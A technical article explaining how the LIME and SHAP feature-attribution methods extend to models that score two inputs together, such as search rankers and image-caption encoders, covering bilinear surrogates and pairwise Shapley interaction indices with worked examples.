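# Extending LIME and SHAP to explain scores over two inputs

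## Explaining a score that depends on two inputs

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Both treat the model as a black box, running it many times on copies of the input with some parts hidden. From the resulting scores, they compute one number for each part, positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu, in which "sneeze" and "headache" in the patient's history count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it.

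Many systems score two inputs together. A search engine rates a document against a query, a record matcher rates two database entries on whether they describe the same customer, and an image-caption model rates a picture against a sentence. People often want to know which part of one input went with which part of the other, and a list of important parts doesn't show this. Extensions of LIME and SHAP show it by also assigning numbers to pairs of parts.

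*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) represents all such systems as one function d(x, y), which takes a query x and an item y and returns a number. In web search, x is a string of characters and y is a web page. In reverse image search both are images, and in recommendation x is a user and y is, for example, a song. The paper treats d as a distance, so a smaller value means a more relevant item, but in the rest of this section a higher score means a better match. A feature is any unit of either input that can be hidden, such as a word, an image patch or a superpixel (a group of similar neighbouring pixels).

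How a model combines its two inputs affects how much computation an explanation needs. A dual encoder turns each input into a vector separately and scores the pair by comparing the vectors, usually with a dot product. A fused model processes both inputs together, so every word of the query can interact with every word of the document. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) call these designs bi-encoders and cross-encoders and compare them in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*. With a dual encoder, a search engine can compute all its document vectors in advance, so a new query needs only one run of the query encoder and a lookup. But each document has to fit into one vector before the query is known, which loses fine detail. A fused model keeps that detail, including negation and exact matches, but needs a full run for every pair, so search engines mostly use fused models to re-rank a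 short list.

Recent releases often supply models for both stages. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), for example, describes embedding models for text and images, which produce vectors of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers, and accompanying rerankers. If an explainer hides parts of both inputs to make 100 altered queries and 100 altered items, there are 10,000 pairs to score. A dual encoder needs 200 encodings to score them all, while a fused model needs 10,000 full runs.

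### Masking and baselines

Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so the explainer has to replace the features it hides. A mask is a choice of which features to keep, and the baseline is the content that replaces the others. For text, the baseline may be a padding token or just the sentence without the word. For an image, it may be a grey patch, a blur or the average colour of the surrounding pixels. Given a baseline, every set S of kept features has a score v(S). The function v is called the value function, and it is the only information about the model that LIME and SHAP use.

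The choice of baseline determines which question an explanation answers. Hamilton and colleagues explained the similarity between two pictures of guitar players, and the explanation centred on the guitar. When they used the second-best search result, an image of a guitar, as the baseline, the credit moved to the player. The explanation then showed why this result ranked above the runner-up, rather than why the two pictures were similar at all.

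When hidden features depend on the kept ones, a method must also choose how to fill them in. It can ignore the kept features, which may produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, or it can average over inputs that agree with the kept features, which is hard to estimate. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, note that the two approaches agree only when the features are statistically independent. They conclude that every method in this family makes assumptions, and that a study should report its baseline and value function along with its heatmap.

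### LIME's weighted linear fit

LIME encodes a mask as a vector z with a 1 for each kept feature and a 0 for each hidden one. It draws a few thousand random masks, scores the altered inputs, and fits a linear model to the scores:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

This simple model is the surrogate, and its coefficients φ_i are the explanation. LIME fits it by least squares, giving each mask the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the mask's distance from the original input and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. To keep the result readable, LIME allows at most K non-zero coefficients. It picks the K features with lasso, which pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. In 2016 this took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest, using 5,000 masks, and about ten minutes for an image network.

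A coefficient approximates how much hiding that word or superpixel would change the score. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two cases where this fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out superpixels will not reveal the reason, whichever ones are chosen. And if the score is highly nonlinear even close to the original input, there may be no linear surrogate that fits. One can check the fit by measuring how well the surrogate predicts the model's own scores on masked inputs, and "faithfulness" below means accuracy in this sense.

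*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) splits LIME into three parts that a user can replace separately: the on/off representation of the input, the sampling method, and the simple model that explains the samples. An extension to two inputs has to change the representation, since there are now two sets of features to switch on and off. To explain matches between the inputs, it must also change the simple model.

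### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

SHAP takes its numbers from cooperative game theory. A group of n players earns a sum together, any subgroup S would have earned v(S), and the problem is to divide the total fairly. Lloyd Shapley gave a solution in 1953. For a player i in the full group N it is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

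The bracket is what i adds by joining S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average increase in v when i arrives, taken over all orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For a model, the players are the features and the earnings are the score.

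The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms. Symmetry means that two players who always add the same amount receive the same credit. The dummy axiom means that a player who never changes v receives nothing. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's credit in it is the sum of that player's credits in the other two. Efficiency means that the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), the full score minus the score with everything masked. Shapley's own list, as given in Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, has three axioms, the first of which covers both efficiency and the dummy property.

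The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms is short, and we can use it to predict the numbers in the example further on. Any game is a sum of simple games, each of which produces a fixed amount if every player in some set T is present and nothing otherwise. In a simple game, the dummy axiom gives players outside T nothing, and symmetry and efficiency divide the amount equally among the members of T. By linearity, a player's share of the full game is the sum of its shares of the simple games. An amount that depends on two features being present together is therefore always split equally between them.

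Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the resulting feature credits SHAP values. Computing them from the formula takes a score for every subset, which is over a million model runs for 20 features. Their shortcut, KernelSHAP, starts from the fact that LIME's surrogate already has the right form. With LIME's weights, which its inventors chose by judgement, the regression does not return Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that it does if one drops the limit on the number of coefficients and gives each mask the weight

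$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where |z| is the number of kept features. The formula is infinite for the empty mask and for the full one. In practice this means that the surrogate has to match the model exactly at those two points, which is efficiency again. In between, the weight is greatest on masks that keep almost nothing or almost everything. With 15 features, a mask that keeps a single one counts 1,716 times as much as a mask that keeps seven. LIME's weights, by contrast, only fall as the mask moves away from the original.

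If the regression covers all the masks, the answer is exact. KernelSHAP normally uses only a sample of them, so its answer is approximate. According to *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), game theorists had fitted additive models to games in this way before KernelSHAP, and had found weights that yield the Shapley value.

### Three matches with one explanation

Suppose the query is "dog ball" and the item is a picture with two regions, the first showing a dog and the second a ball. Let M be a 2×2 table with an entry M_ij for each word i and region j, and let the score be the sum of the entries for which the mask keeps both the word and the region. A dual encoder that averages its word vectors, averages its region vectors and takes the dot product of the two averages has a score of this form, up to a constant factor.

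Three models with different tables can all give the full pair a score of 2. The first matches "dog" with the dog and "ball" with the ball, so its table is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The second matches each word with the other object, so its table is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The third matches each word with both objects at half strength, so its table is [[.5, .5], [.5, .5]].

LIME and SHAP are usually applied by keeping one input whole and masking the other. Hamilton and colleagues write the value function as v₁(S) = d(x, mask(y, S)), and swapping the roles of x and y explains the query instead. With the query whole, each region adds its full column sum whenever it appears, and that sum is 1 in all three tables. With the picture whole, each word adds its row sum, which is also 1. Each list therefore adds up to 2, and the two lists together add up to 4, twice the score. This happens because every match needs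 both a word and a region, and each list credits the whole match to its own side. Neither list is wrong, since each is efficient in its own game.

The alternative is to put all four features in one game and mask both inputs at once, v₂(S) = d(mask(x, S), mask(y, S)). In the first model, "dog" adds 1 if the dog region was added before it and 0 otherwise. In a random order that happens half the time, so the word's Shapley value is 0.5. The same is true of every feature in every table, so the four values add up to 2. Sarpong and Commey show the same contrast with the function x₁·x₂ at (1, 1). Each feature gets 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0), but the second gets the full 1 from a baseline of (1, 0), where the first is already present.

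| Table M | Full score | Credit per feature, other input whole | Credit per feature, both inputs masked | Score with only "dog" and the dog region kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| [[.5, .5], [.5, .5]] | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reader could not tell from the credits whether the model matches correctly or crosses its matches. LIME has the same problem. An unweighted linear fit to all 16 masks also gives each feature 0.5, and it predicts 1.5 for the full pair instead of 2. The problem gets worse with larger inputs. Ten words and 50 regions have 500 possible matches, but their row and column sums fix only 59 independent numbers.

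The two ways of masking fail for different reasons, though. When one input is left whole, each of the three models scores every mask as the number of features kept in the other input, so no analysis of these scores could tell the models apart. Joint masking does produce different scores, as the last column of the table shows, but reducing them to one number per feature removes the difference.

### What a pair adds

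To get the difference back, one can compare four scores:

$$v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is the second difference, which is the score with word i and region j both kept, minus the score with only word i, minus the score with only region j, plus the score with neither. The last term is added back because the two subtractions remove it twice. In the example, a word or region alone scores zero, so the second difference for word i and region j is M_ij, and computing it for every word and region recovers the whole table. For the two words together, the second difference is correctly zero because the model never matches a word with a word.

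The subtractions are needed because, in real models, a feature often changes the score by itself. Suppose the fully masked pair scores 0.2, the word "dog" adds 0.3 whatever the picture shows, and its match with the dog region adds 1. The score is then 1.5 with both the word and the region present, 0.5 with only the word, 0.2 with only the region, and 0.2 with neither. The second difference is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1, which is the effect of the match alone.

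In most models, what a pair adds depends on which other features are present. The table doesn't show this because its entries simply add. If the third model's score is capped at 1, "dog" and the dog region add 0.5 when everything else is masked, but −0.5 (1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5) when the other word and region are present. A pair thus has many second differences, one for each set of other features that the mask might keep, and a method has to reduce them to one number. To do this, LIME's extension fits a surrogate with a term for each pair, and SHAP's divides what each larger group of features adds among the pairs inside it.

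## Extending LIME with a term for each pair of features

LIME's usual surrogate has a constant and one slope for each feature. For a query and an item, let z be the mask on the query and w the mask on the item. The extended surrogate adds one coefficient for every cross-input pair:

$$g(z,w) = c + \sum_i a_i z_i + \sum_j b_j w_j + \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\, z_i w_j$$

In matrix notation this is c + a·z + b·w + zᵀMw. The form is called bilinear because it is linear in each mask when the other is fixed.

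The constant c estimates the score of the fully masked pair. The slope a_i is what query feature i adds while the whole item is hidden, and b_j is what item feature j adds while the whole query is hidden. The product z_i w_j is 1 only if the masks keep both features, so M_ij is what the two add beyond their separate effects. In the earlier example where "dog" also changed the score by itself, the fit returns c = 0.2, a slope of 0.3 for "dog" and an entry of 1 in M for "dog" and the dog region.

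What a pair adds can depend on which other features are present. If the explainer keeps each feature independently with probability p and weights all masks equally, then with enough masks M_ij is the mean of the pair's second differences over the masks drawn for the other features. This mean can depend heavily on p, and even its sign can change. In the earlier model whose score is capped at 1, "dog" and the dog region have a second difference of −0.5 when the other word and region are both present, and 0.5 otherwise. The fitted entry is therefore 0.25 at p = 0.5 but −0.31 at p = 0.9.

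When the whole item is visible, the total effect of query feature i is a_i plus the sum of row i of M. Ordinary LIME estimates this total when it masks only the query, and some explainers for record matching estimate only such totals. A bilinear fit therefore gives the first-order effects of both query features and item features, in addition to the pair terms.

### A linear fit to a pure match

Consider a score that is 1 if the masks keep both "dog" and the dog region, and 0 otherwise. With one feature on each side, the score is just zw. If each feature stays with probability p, independently of the other, we can rewrite it as

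$$zw = -p^2 + pz + pw + (z-p)(w-p)$$

The last term has mean zero and is uncorrelated with both z and w, so no choice of slopes can reduce the error it contributes. The other terms are therefore the best linear fit, which gives each feature a slope of p and explains a share R² = 2p/(1+p) of the variance in the scores.

| Probability p of keeping a feature | Slope of each feature | Sum of slopes | R² | Fitted score, both kept (true score 1) | Fitted score, both hidden (true score 0) |
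|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.82 | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.81 |

At p = 0.9 the linear surrogate fits well, but its slopes add up to 1.8 for a score of 1, and a negative constant offsets the excess. The surrogate is badly wrong only when both features are hidden. This happens in one mask out of 100, so the error barely lowers R². The bilinear surrogate fits exactly at every p, with M = 1 and all other coefficients zero.

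A good local fit therefore does not show that interactions are absent. The problem gets worse closer to the original input, because as p approaches 1, so does R², and each slope approaches the full credit that a feature gets when the other input is left whole. LIME's locality weights have a similar effect, since they count lightly masked inputs more. A test for matches should compare linear and bilinear surrogates on masks that hide a substantial part of both inputs.

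By the same arithmetic, if a score needs k features at once, the best linear fit gives each of them a slope of p^(k−1). *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) derives the case p = 1/2 for a simple shape detector. When the locality weights are nearly equal, LIME gives each of the k superpixels that contain part of the shape a coefficient of about 1/2^(k−1). If the shape crosses two superpixels, each gets about 1/2, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape.

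Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* that, for models with many pairs, a feature's first-order credit is its own coefficient plus p times the sum of its pair coefficients. In the pure match this is 0 + p × 1, the slope in the table.

### Adding interactions after the linear fit

Interactions are common in real classifiers too. *Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced Mahé, which extends LIME's surrogate for models with a single input. Mahé first fits a linear surrogate to the scores of up to 5,000 altered inputs. It then trains a small neural network on the same scores and uses the network's weights to find groups of features that interact. Finally, it freezes the linear surrogate and trains more small networks, one for each group, on the linear surrogate's error.

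The linear surrogate for a classifier that rates the sentiment of film reviews had a mean squared error of 0.101 on held-out samples. Adding one interaction lowered the error to 0.056, and adding all the detected interactions lowered it to 0.024. For an image classifier, ResNet152, the error fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.25 to 0.16. These averages cover only inputs in which the method detected an interaction, which were at least 80% of those tested. For the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland", the linear fit had an R² of 0.62. Adding the group "not, bad" raised it to 0.75, and adding "not, bad, bland" raised it to 0.92.

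Tsang and colleagues also asked 60 online workers to choose between LIME's explanations of 40 sentences and versions that included one interaction. The version with the interaction won the majority vote for 65% of the sentences. This shows that the workers tended to prefer those versions, but not that they understood the model better. Tsang and colleagues warn that the detection step may find the wrong groups.

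Mahé fits the linear part first, which suits its aim of refining a linear explanation but would understate matches between two inputs. In the pure match at p = 0.9, the linear part has a slope of 0.9 for each feature, which leaves a residual of (z − 0.9)(w − 0.9). This is only 0.01 at the original input, so the interaction would get almost no credit even though it is the whole score. Fitting all the coefficients of the bilinear surrogate together avoids this.

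### Pairs within one input

A bilinear surrogate pairs features only across the two inputs, while a full quadratic surrogate also pairs features within each input, such as two words of the query or two regions of the item. With 50 superpixels on each side, the bilinear form has 1 + 50 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,601 coefficients, and the quadratic form has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051. The gap widens when one side has many more features than the other. Baniecki and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a dual encoder for images and captions, with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens. Only 5,880 of the 25,425 possible pairs are cross-input.

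Leaving out the within-input pairs has little effect on M. By the same rewriting as before, if the masks are independent and equally weighted, the part of a within-input pair that the slopes cannot capture is uncorrelated with every cross-input term. The omitted pairs change the slopes and add noise, but with enough masks they do not shift M. They still matter for predicting the scores accurately and for seeing how the model processes each input. For example, "not" and "bad" interact within a sentence, and Tsang and colleagues found that superpixels of the same object often interact too, though some of those interactions may come from how the segmentation divided the picture.

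Groups of three features are harder, because a match can depend on two words together. Suppose a score is 1 only if the masks keep "hot", "dog" and the region with a sausage in a bun. At p = 0.9, a bilinear fit gives each word a match of 0.9 with the region, so the matches again add up to 1.8 for a score of 1. The fit's R² is 0.96, so R² barely reflects the error. Here the explainer can fix the problem by treating "hot dog" as one feature.

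When both inputs have the same kind of features, a quadratic surrogate can be much smaller. Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, approximate the distance between two inputs x and y by

$$(x-y)^\top A\,(x-y) = x^\top A x + y^\top A y - 2x^\top A y$$

For sentences, x and y are vectors that record which words each sentence contains. The single matrix A sets both the within-input and the cross-input coefficients. With a vocabulary of 50 words, A has 1,275 free parameters, or 50 if it must be diagonal. The fit requires A to be positive semidefinite so that the surrogate never returns a negative distance.

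One example compares "A man is playing a harp" with "A man is playing a keyboard", which the model placed at a distance of 0.38. "Harp" and "keyboard" each contribute to the distance because only one sentence contains them. A negative entry for the pair offsets part of their contribution, presumably because both are musical instruments. Words that the sentences share contribute zero because their entries in x and y cancel. The surrogate therefore explains why two inputs differ, but it cannot show which shared words make them similar. It also cannot compare a caption with a picture, because they have no features in common.

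### Sampling and weighting the masks

To estimate M_ij, the explainer needs some masks that keep both features, some that keep only one, and some that keep neither. Masks that keep neither are the rarest when p is above 0.5. Among 1,000 masks, about 250 keep neither feature of a given pair at p = 0.5, 90 at p = 0.7 and 10 at p = 0.9. With the same noise in the scores, estimating an entry of M takes 4 times as many masks as estimating a slope in a linear fit to the same precision at p = 0.5, and 11 times as many at p = 0.9.

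Baniecki and colleagues point out, however, that heavily masked images become unrecognisable and heavily masked captions ambiguous, so a model's scores on them may have little to do with its behaviour on normal inputs. Their method lets users choose p, and values above one half favour lightly masked inputs. Since p can change the size and even the sign of a match, an explanation should include the value of p used to produce it.

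Extending LIME to two inputs also requires choosing how to measure closeness to the original pair. For a single image, LIME can use the cosine between the mask and a mask that keeps everything, as *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes. This cosine is √(k/n) when the mask keeps k of n superpixels. Two inputs give two such measures, which must be combined. Ramamurthy and colleagues add a LIME weight for x to a LIME weight for y. The second-order LIME that Hamilton and colleagues tested on image search uses one exponential of the total squared change in both images, which is equivalent to multiplying a weight for each image.

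The difference matters when the query is intact and the item is almost completely masked. Such a mask still has about half the maximum weight if the weights are added, but may have almost none if they are multiplied. These are the masks that separate a word's own effect from the effect of its matches. A fit with multiplied weights may therefore predict scores well near the original pair but leave the division between a, b and M uncertain.

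### When there are too few scores

A surrogate with 2,601 coefficients needs at least 2,601 scores. With fewer, the fit is underdetermined, so infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce the scores exactly. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) states this condition for a version of KernelSHAP that adds chosen interaction terms to the regression. The number of sampled masks has to exceed the number of terms.

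If the explainer scores every masked query against every masked item, it needs at least 51 masks on each side to determine all 2,601 coefficients, however many scores it collects. For example, ten query masks and 1,000 item masks give 10,000 scores, but these can determine at most 10 × 51 = 510 coefficients, because the query has taken only ten different forms. If the masks are varied enough, 51 on each side are sufficient, and a dual encoder needs only 102 encodings to score all their combinations. A full quadratic surrogate would need at least 1,276 masks on each side to determine the within-input pairs.

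When a fit is underdetermined, several sets of coefficients match the scores equally well, and the penalty determines which one is chosen. Suppose that every sampled mask either keeps both the dog region and the grass next to it or hides both. The scores can then show that "dog" matches something in those two regions, but not which one. If the two coefficients must sum to 1, an L2 penalty (ridge or weight decay), which adds up their squares, gives each region 0.5, because 0.25 + 0.25 is less than 1 + 0. An L1 penalty adds up absolute values, so it is 1 for either split, and the result depends on the solver. If the two regions differ in just a few masks, L1 tends to give all the credit to one of them.

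An L1 penalty is the natural choice when each word matches a few regions, and Hamilton and colleagues use one in their second-order LIME. It works less well when a word matches many regions. Suppose a single word matches all 50 regions equally, so that the score is the share of regions kept if the word is present and 0 if it is not. At p = 0.9, a slope of 0.9 for the word explains 98% of the variance without any match terms. A moderately strong L1 penalty then sets all 50 entries of M to zero, and the picture wrongly appears not to matter.

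Another option is to limit the rank of M, which forces its rows to be mixtures of a few shared patterns. A 50 × 50 matrix of rank 1 has 99 free numbers, and one of rank 5 has 475. A low rank suits a query whose words all match the same parts of the picture, but it can lose a one-to-one matching. The table [[1, 0], [0, 1]] from the earlier example has rank 2. One of the rank-1 tables closest to it is [[.5, .5], [.5, .5]], the table of the model that matches each word with both objects at half strength.

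### Bilinear surrogates for images and captions

*Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models* (Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis, 2023) introduced InteractionLIME, a bilinear extension of LIME for dual encoders. Its surrogate, c + zᵀMw, has no slopes for single features, so any effect that a word has by itself must go into M. If a word adds 0.3 to the score whatever the picture shows, and a typical mask keeps 140 of 200 patches, the fit represents this as a match of about 0.002 between the word and every patch.

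Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method because the original code was not available. They used it as a baseline for their own gradient-based method in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*. They drew 1,000 pairs of masks, hiding each word or patch with probability 0.3, and replaced hidden words with padding tokens and hidden patches with the average colour of the image. They weighted each pair of masks by the average of two cosine similarities, one between the original and masked captions and one between the original and masked images, and then fitted M by gradient descent with weight decay.

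They then deleted features in order of their credit and measured the area under the resulting score curve, where a smaller area means the explanation ranked the important features higher. On a CLIP model fine-tuned on captioned photographs, deleting words gave an area of 4.05 for InteractionLIME, 4.32 for the gradient method and 7.52 for a random order. Deleting image patches gave 83.4, 65.9 and 85.0 respectively, so InteractionLIME was hardly better than a random order there. In a separate test on the same model, the patch to which InteractionLIME gave the highest credit for a named object lay inside that object's bounding box in 38% of cases, compared with 83% for the gradient method.

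Moeller and colleagues suspect that the imbalance comes from the numbers of features, since a caption has about ten tokens and an image about 200 patches. M therefore has roughly 2,000 entries to estimate from 1,000 scores, so the weight decay must have determined much of the result. A total for each of ten words is easy to estimate from 1,000 scores, even when the individual entries are not. The test is still weak evidence against bilinear surrogates in general, because it used a competitor's reconstruction, which Moeller and colleagues say was sensitive to its settings, and too few scores for the number of patches.

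The most direct remedy is to use fewer features. Merging the 200 patches into 20 superpixels would leave 200 matches with a ten-word caption, few enough to fit from 1,000 scores. Baniecki and colleagues instead suggest ranking features by their first-order credit and fitting pairs only among the top ones. The top 72 features form 2,556 pairs. But this screening can miss important matches. A word that gains 1 from one region and loses 1 from another has a first-order credit of zero, so the screening would drop it before the fit.

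Users who need only one number per feature can leave out the pair terms. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that KernelSHAP returns the same credits as a fit with all pair terms if it samples each mask together with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the mask hides. For a pure match, subtracting the complement's score from the mask's score gives zw − (1−z)(1−w) = z + w − 1, which is linear. This subtraction removes the product zw, so measuring the matches themselves still requires pair terms.

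Whatever the penalty, the surrogate should be tested on masks that were not used to fit it, because an underdetermined surrogate can reproduce its training scores perfectly. If the explainer combined every query mask with every item mask, each test pair should use a new query mask and a new item mask. Repeating the fit with a different penalty also helps, because entries of M that change a great deal reflect the penalty more than the model.

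## Extending SHAP by sharing credit among pairs of features

SHAP's extension to pairs first assigns a number to every set of features, so that together the numbers exactly reproduce the model's output on every mask. It then divides the number for each set of three or more features among the pairs in that set. Several rules exist for this division, and they give different results whenever three or more features interact.

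### Dividends

The dividend of a set of features is what the set adds to the score beyond everything its smaller subsets add. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1963. For a set S, the dividend is

$$a(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} a(T) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The empty set's dividend is the score of the input pair with every feature masked. A single feature's dividend is the change from that score when only that feature is kept. The dividend of a pair of features is its second difference with all other features masked. For three features, the dividend is the amount by which keeping the third changes the second difference of the other two. The score of any mask is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of the features it keeps, including the empty set. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, give formulas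 for converting between scores, dividends and some of the indices below.

The earlier model that matches "dog" and "ball" with both regions at half strength and caps its score at 1 has only five non-zero dividends. Each of the four word-region pairs has a dividend of 0.5. Any three features score 1, which is the sum of the dividends of the two word-region pairs they contain, so every set of three has a dividend of 0. All four features together also score 1, but the dividends of their four pairs add up to 2, so the full set has a dividend of −1.

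The simple games in the proof of Shapley's theorem are dividends under another name, so the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a(T)}{|T|}$$

In the capped model, each feature gets half of each of its two pair dividends and a quarter of the dividend of −1, so its Shapley value is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. The four Shapley values add up to the score of 1.

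### Why the Shapley axioms no longer settle the answer

Suppose again that a score is 1 if the mask keeps "hot", "dog" and the region with a sausage in a bun, and 0 otherwise. The only non-zero dividend is 1, for the set of three. An explanation now gives each feature a credit and each pair a credit. By symmetry the three features all get the same number c, and the three pairs all get the same number b. Efficiency requires

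$$3b + 3c = 1$$

Linearity and the dummy axiom add no further condition on b and c. If the explanation has no pair terms, then b = 0 and c = 1/3, which is the Shapley value. With pair terms, infinitely many solutions satisfy all four axioms. Every index below therefore either satisfies an additional requirement or violates efficiency.

### The Shapley interaction index

Guillermo Owen defined an interaction index for pairs of players in 1972. As Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, recount, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger sets. For features i and j it is

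$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the pair's second difference when the mask also keeps the features in T. If i and j are merged into a single feature and all the features are put in random order, the weight on T is the probability that exactly the features in T come before the merged pair.

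*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives the index from linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and a recursive axiom. Under the recursive axiom, the interaction of i and j is the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus its Shapley value when j is absent. In the "hot dog" example, if the sausage region is always visible, the two words share a score of 1 and "hot" gets 1/2. Without the region, "hot" gets 0, so the index for "hot" and the region is 1/2.

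Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and replace it with a condition on partnerships. A partnership is a group of features, such as "hot" and "dog" here, that affects the score only when all its members are present and so behaves like a single feature.

The index does not satisfy efficiency, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) also notes. Its credits for single features are the Shapley values, which already add up to the whole score, and the pair credits are added to these. In the example, the credits total 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5, but the score is 1.

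This double counting is easy to overlook. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) measures how far models that predict the survival of brain-tumour patients combine a tissue image with gene activity. It treats each input as one player. In its worked example, the score is 0 with both inputs masked, 0.4 with only the image, 0.6 with only the genes and 1.05 with both. By the paper's formulas, the credits are 0.425 for the image and 0.625 for the genes, which already add up to 1.05. But the paper prints 0.6 for the genes, so the total appears to reach 1.05 only when an interaction of 0.025 is added.

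The dividends are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.05, so the interaction is 4.8% of the score, twice the 2.4% in the paper. Swift and colleagues report average interaction shares of 3% to 5% for four model designs. Even if these were roughly doubled, interaction would be a small part of the prediction. The choice of baseline mattered more. For one design, replacing a missing input with zeros instead of the average input raised the share from 3% to 12%.

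Subtracting half of each pair's index from the Shapley value of each member restores efficiency. In the "hot dog" example, this leaves every feature with 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that the corrected credits can have the wrong sign. Their example is a model whose three features each add 1 and together add a further c. By their formula, each feature's own credit is 1 − c/6 (the paper prints 1 − c/3), which is negative for c above 6 even though every feature raises the score by itself.

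### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep the four Shapley axioms and add a fifth, the interaction distribution axiom. When pairs are the largest sets in the explanation, it says that single features get no share of the dividends of larger sets. This gives c = 0 and b = 1/3 in the example. In general, a feature's own credit is its dividend, v({i}) − v(∅), and each larger dividend is split equally among the pairs inside its set:

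$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{a(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}$$

In one test, Dhamdhere and colleagues used QANet, a model that takes a question and a paragraph and answers by marking a span in the paragraph. Earlier analyses had shown which question words the model relied on, but not which paragraph words it paired them with. The pair credits showed that the model matched "percentage" in a question with "percent" in the paragraph. Because the exact index needs a score for every subset of words, they first picked out a few influential words with a gradient method and computed interactions only among those.

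Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, criticise the Shapley-Taylor index for basing a feature's own credit on a single comparison in which every other feature is hidden. They imagine eleven people working on a task. Each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, except that a person working alone achieves nothing. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0 and divides the whole output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, at +0.1 each. The pairs therefore appear to cooperate when they actually reduce each other's output. Tsai and colleagues' own index gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.09.

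Search models may well behave like this too, since their scores on heavily masked inputs can be unreliable.

### The faithful Shapley index

Tsai and colleagues start instead from KernelSHAP's regression. They add a term for each pair, keep the same weights on the masks, and require an exact fit on the empty and full masks. The fitted coefficients are the faithful Shapley index, or Faith-Shap. Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only index from a weighted fit of this kind that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency.

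With three features, KernelSHAP's weights are equal for masks that keep one feature and masks that keep two. In the "hot dog" example, the surrogate predicts c for one feature and b + 2c for two, and both should be 0. Since b = 1/3 − c, the fit minimises

$$c^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + c\right)^2$$

The minimum is at c = −1/6, so b = 1/2. The credit is negative because it offsets pair terms that are too large when the mask keeps only two of the three features, not because "hot" ever lowers the score.

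In both Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor, adding half of a feature's pair credits to its own credit gives its Shapley value. The sum is −1/6 + 1/2 = 1/3 for Faith-Shap and 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor. The indices differ in how they divide this total between the feature's own credit and its pair credits.

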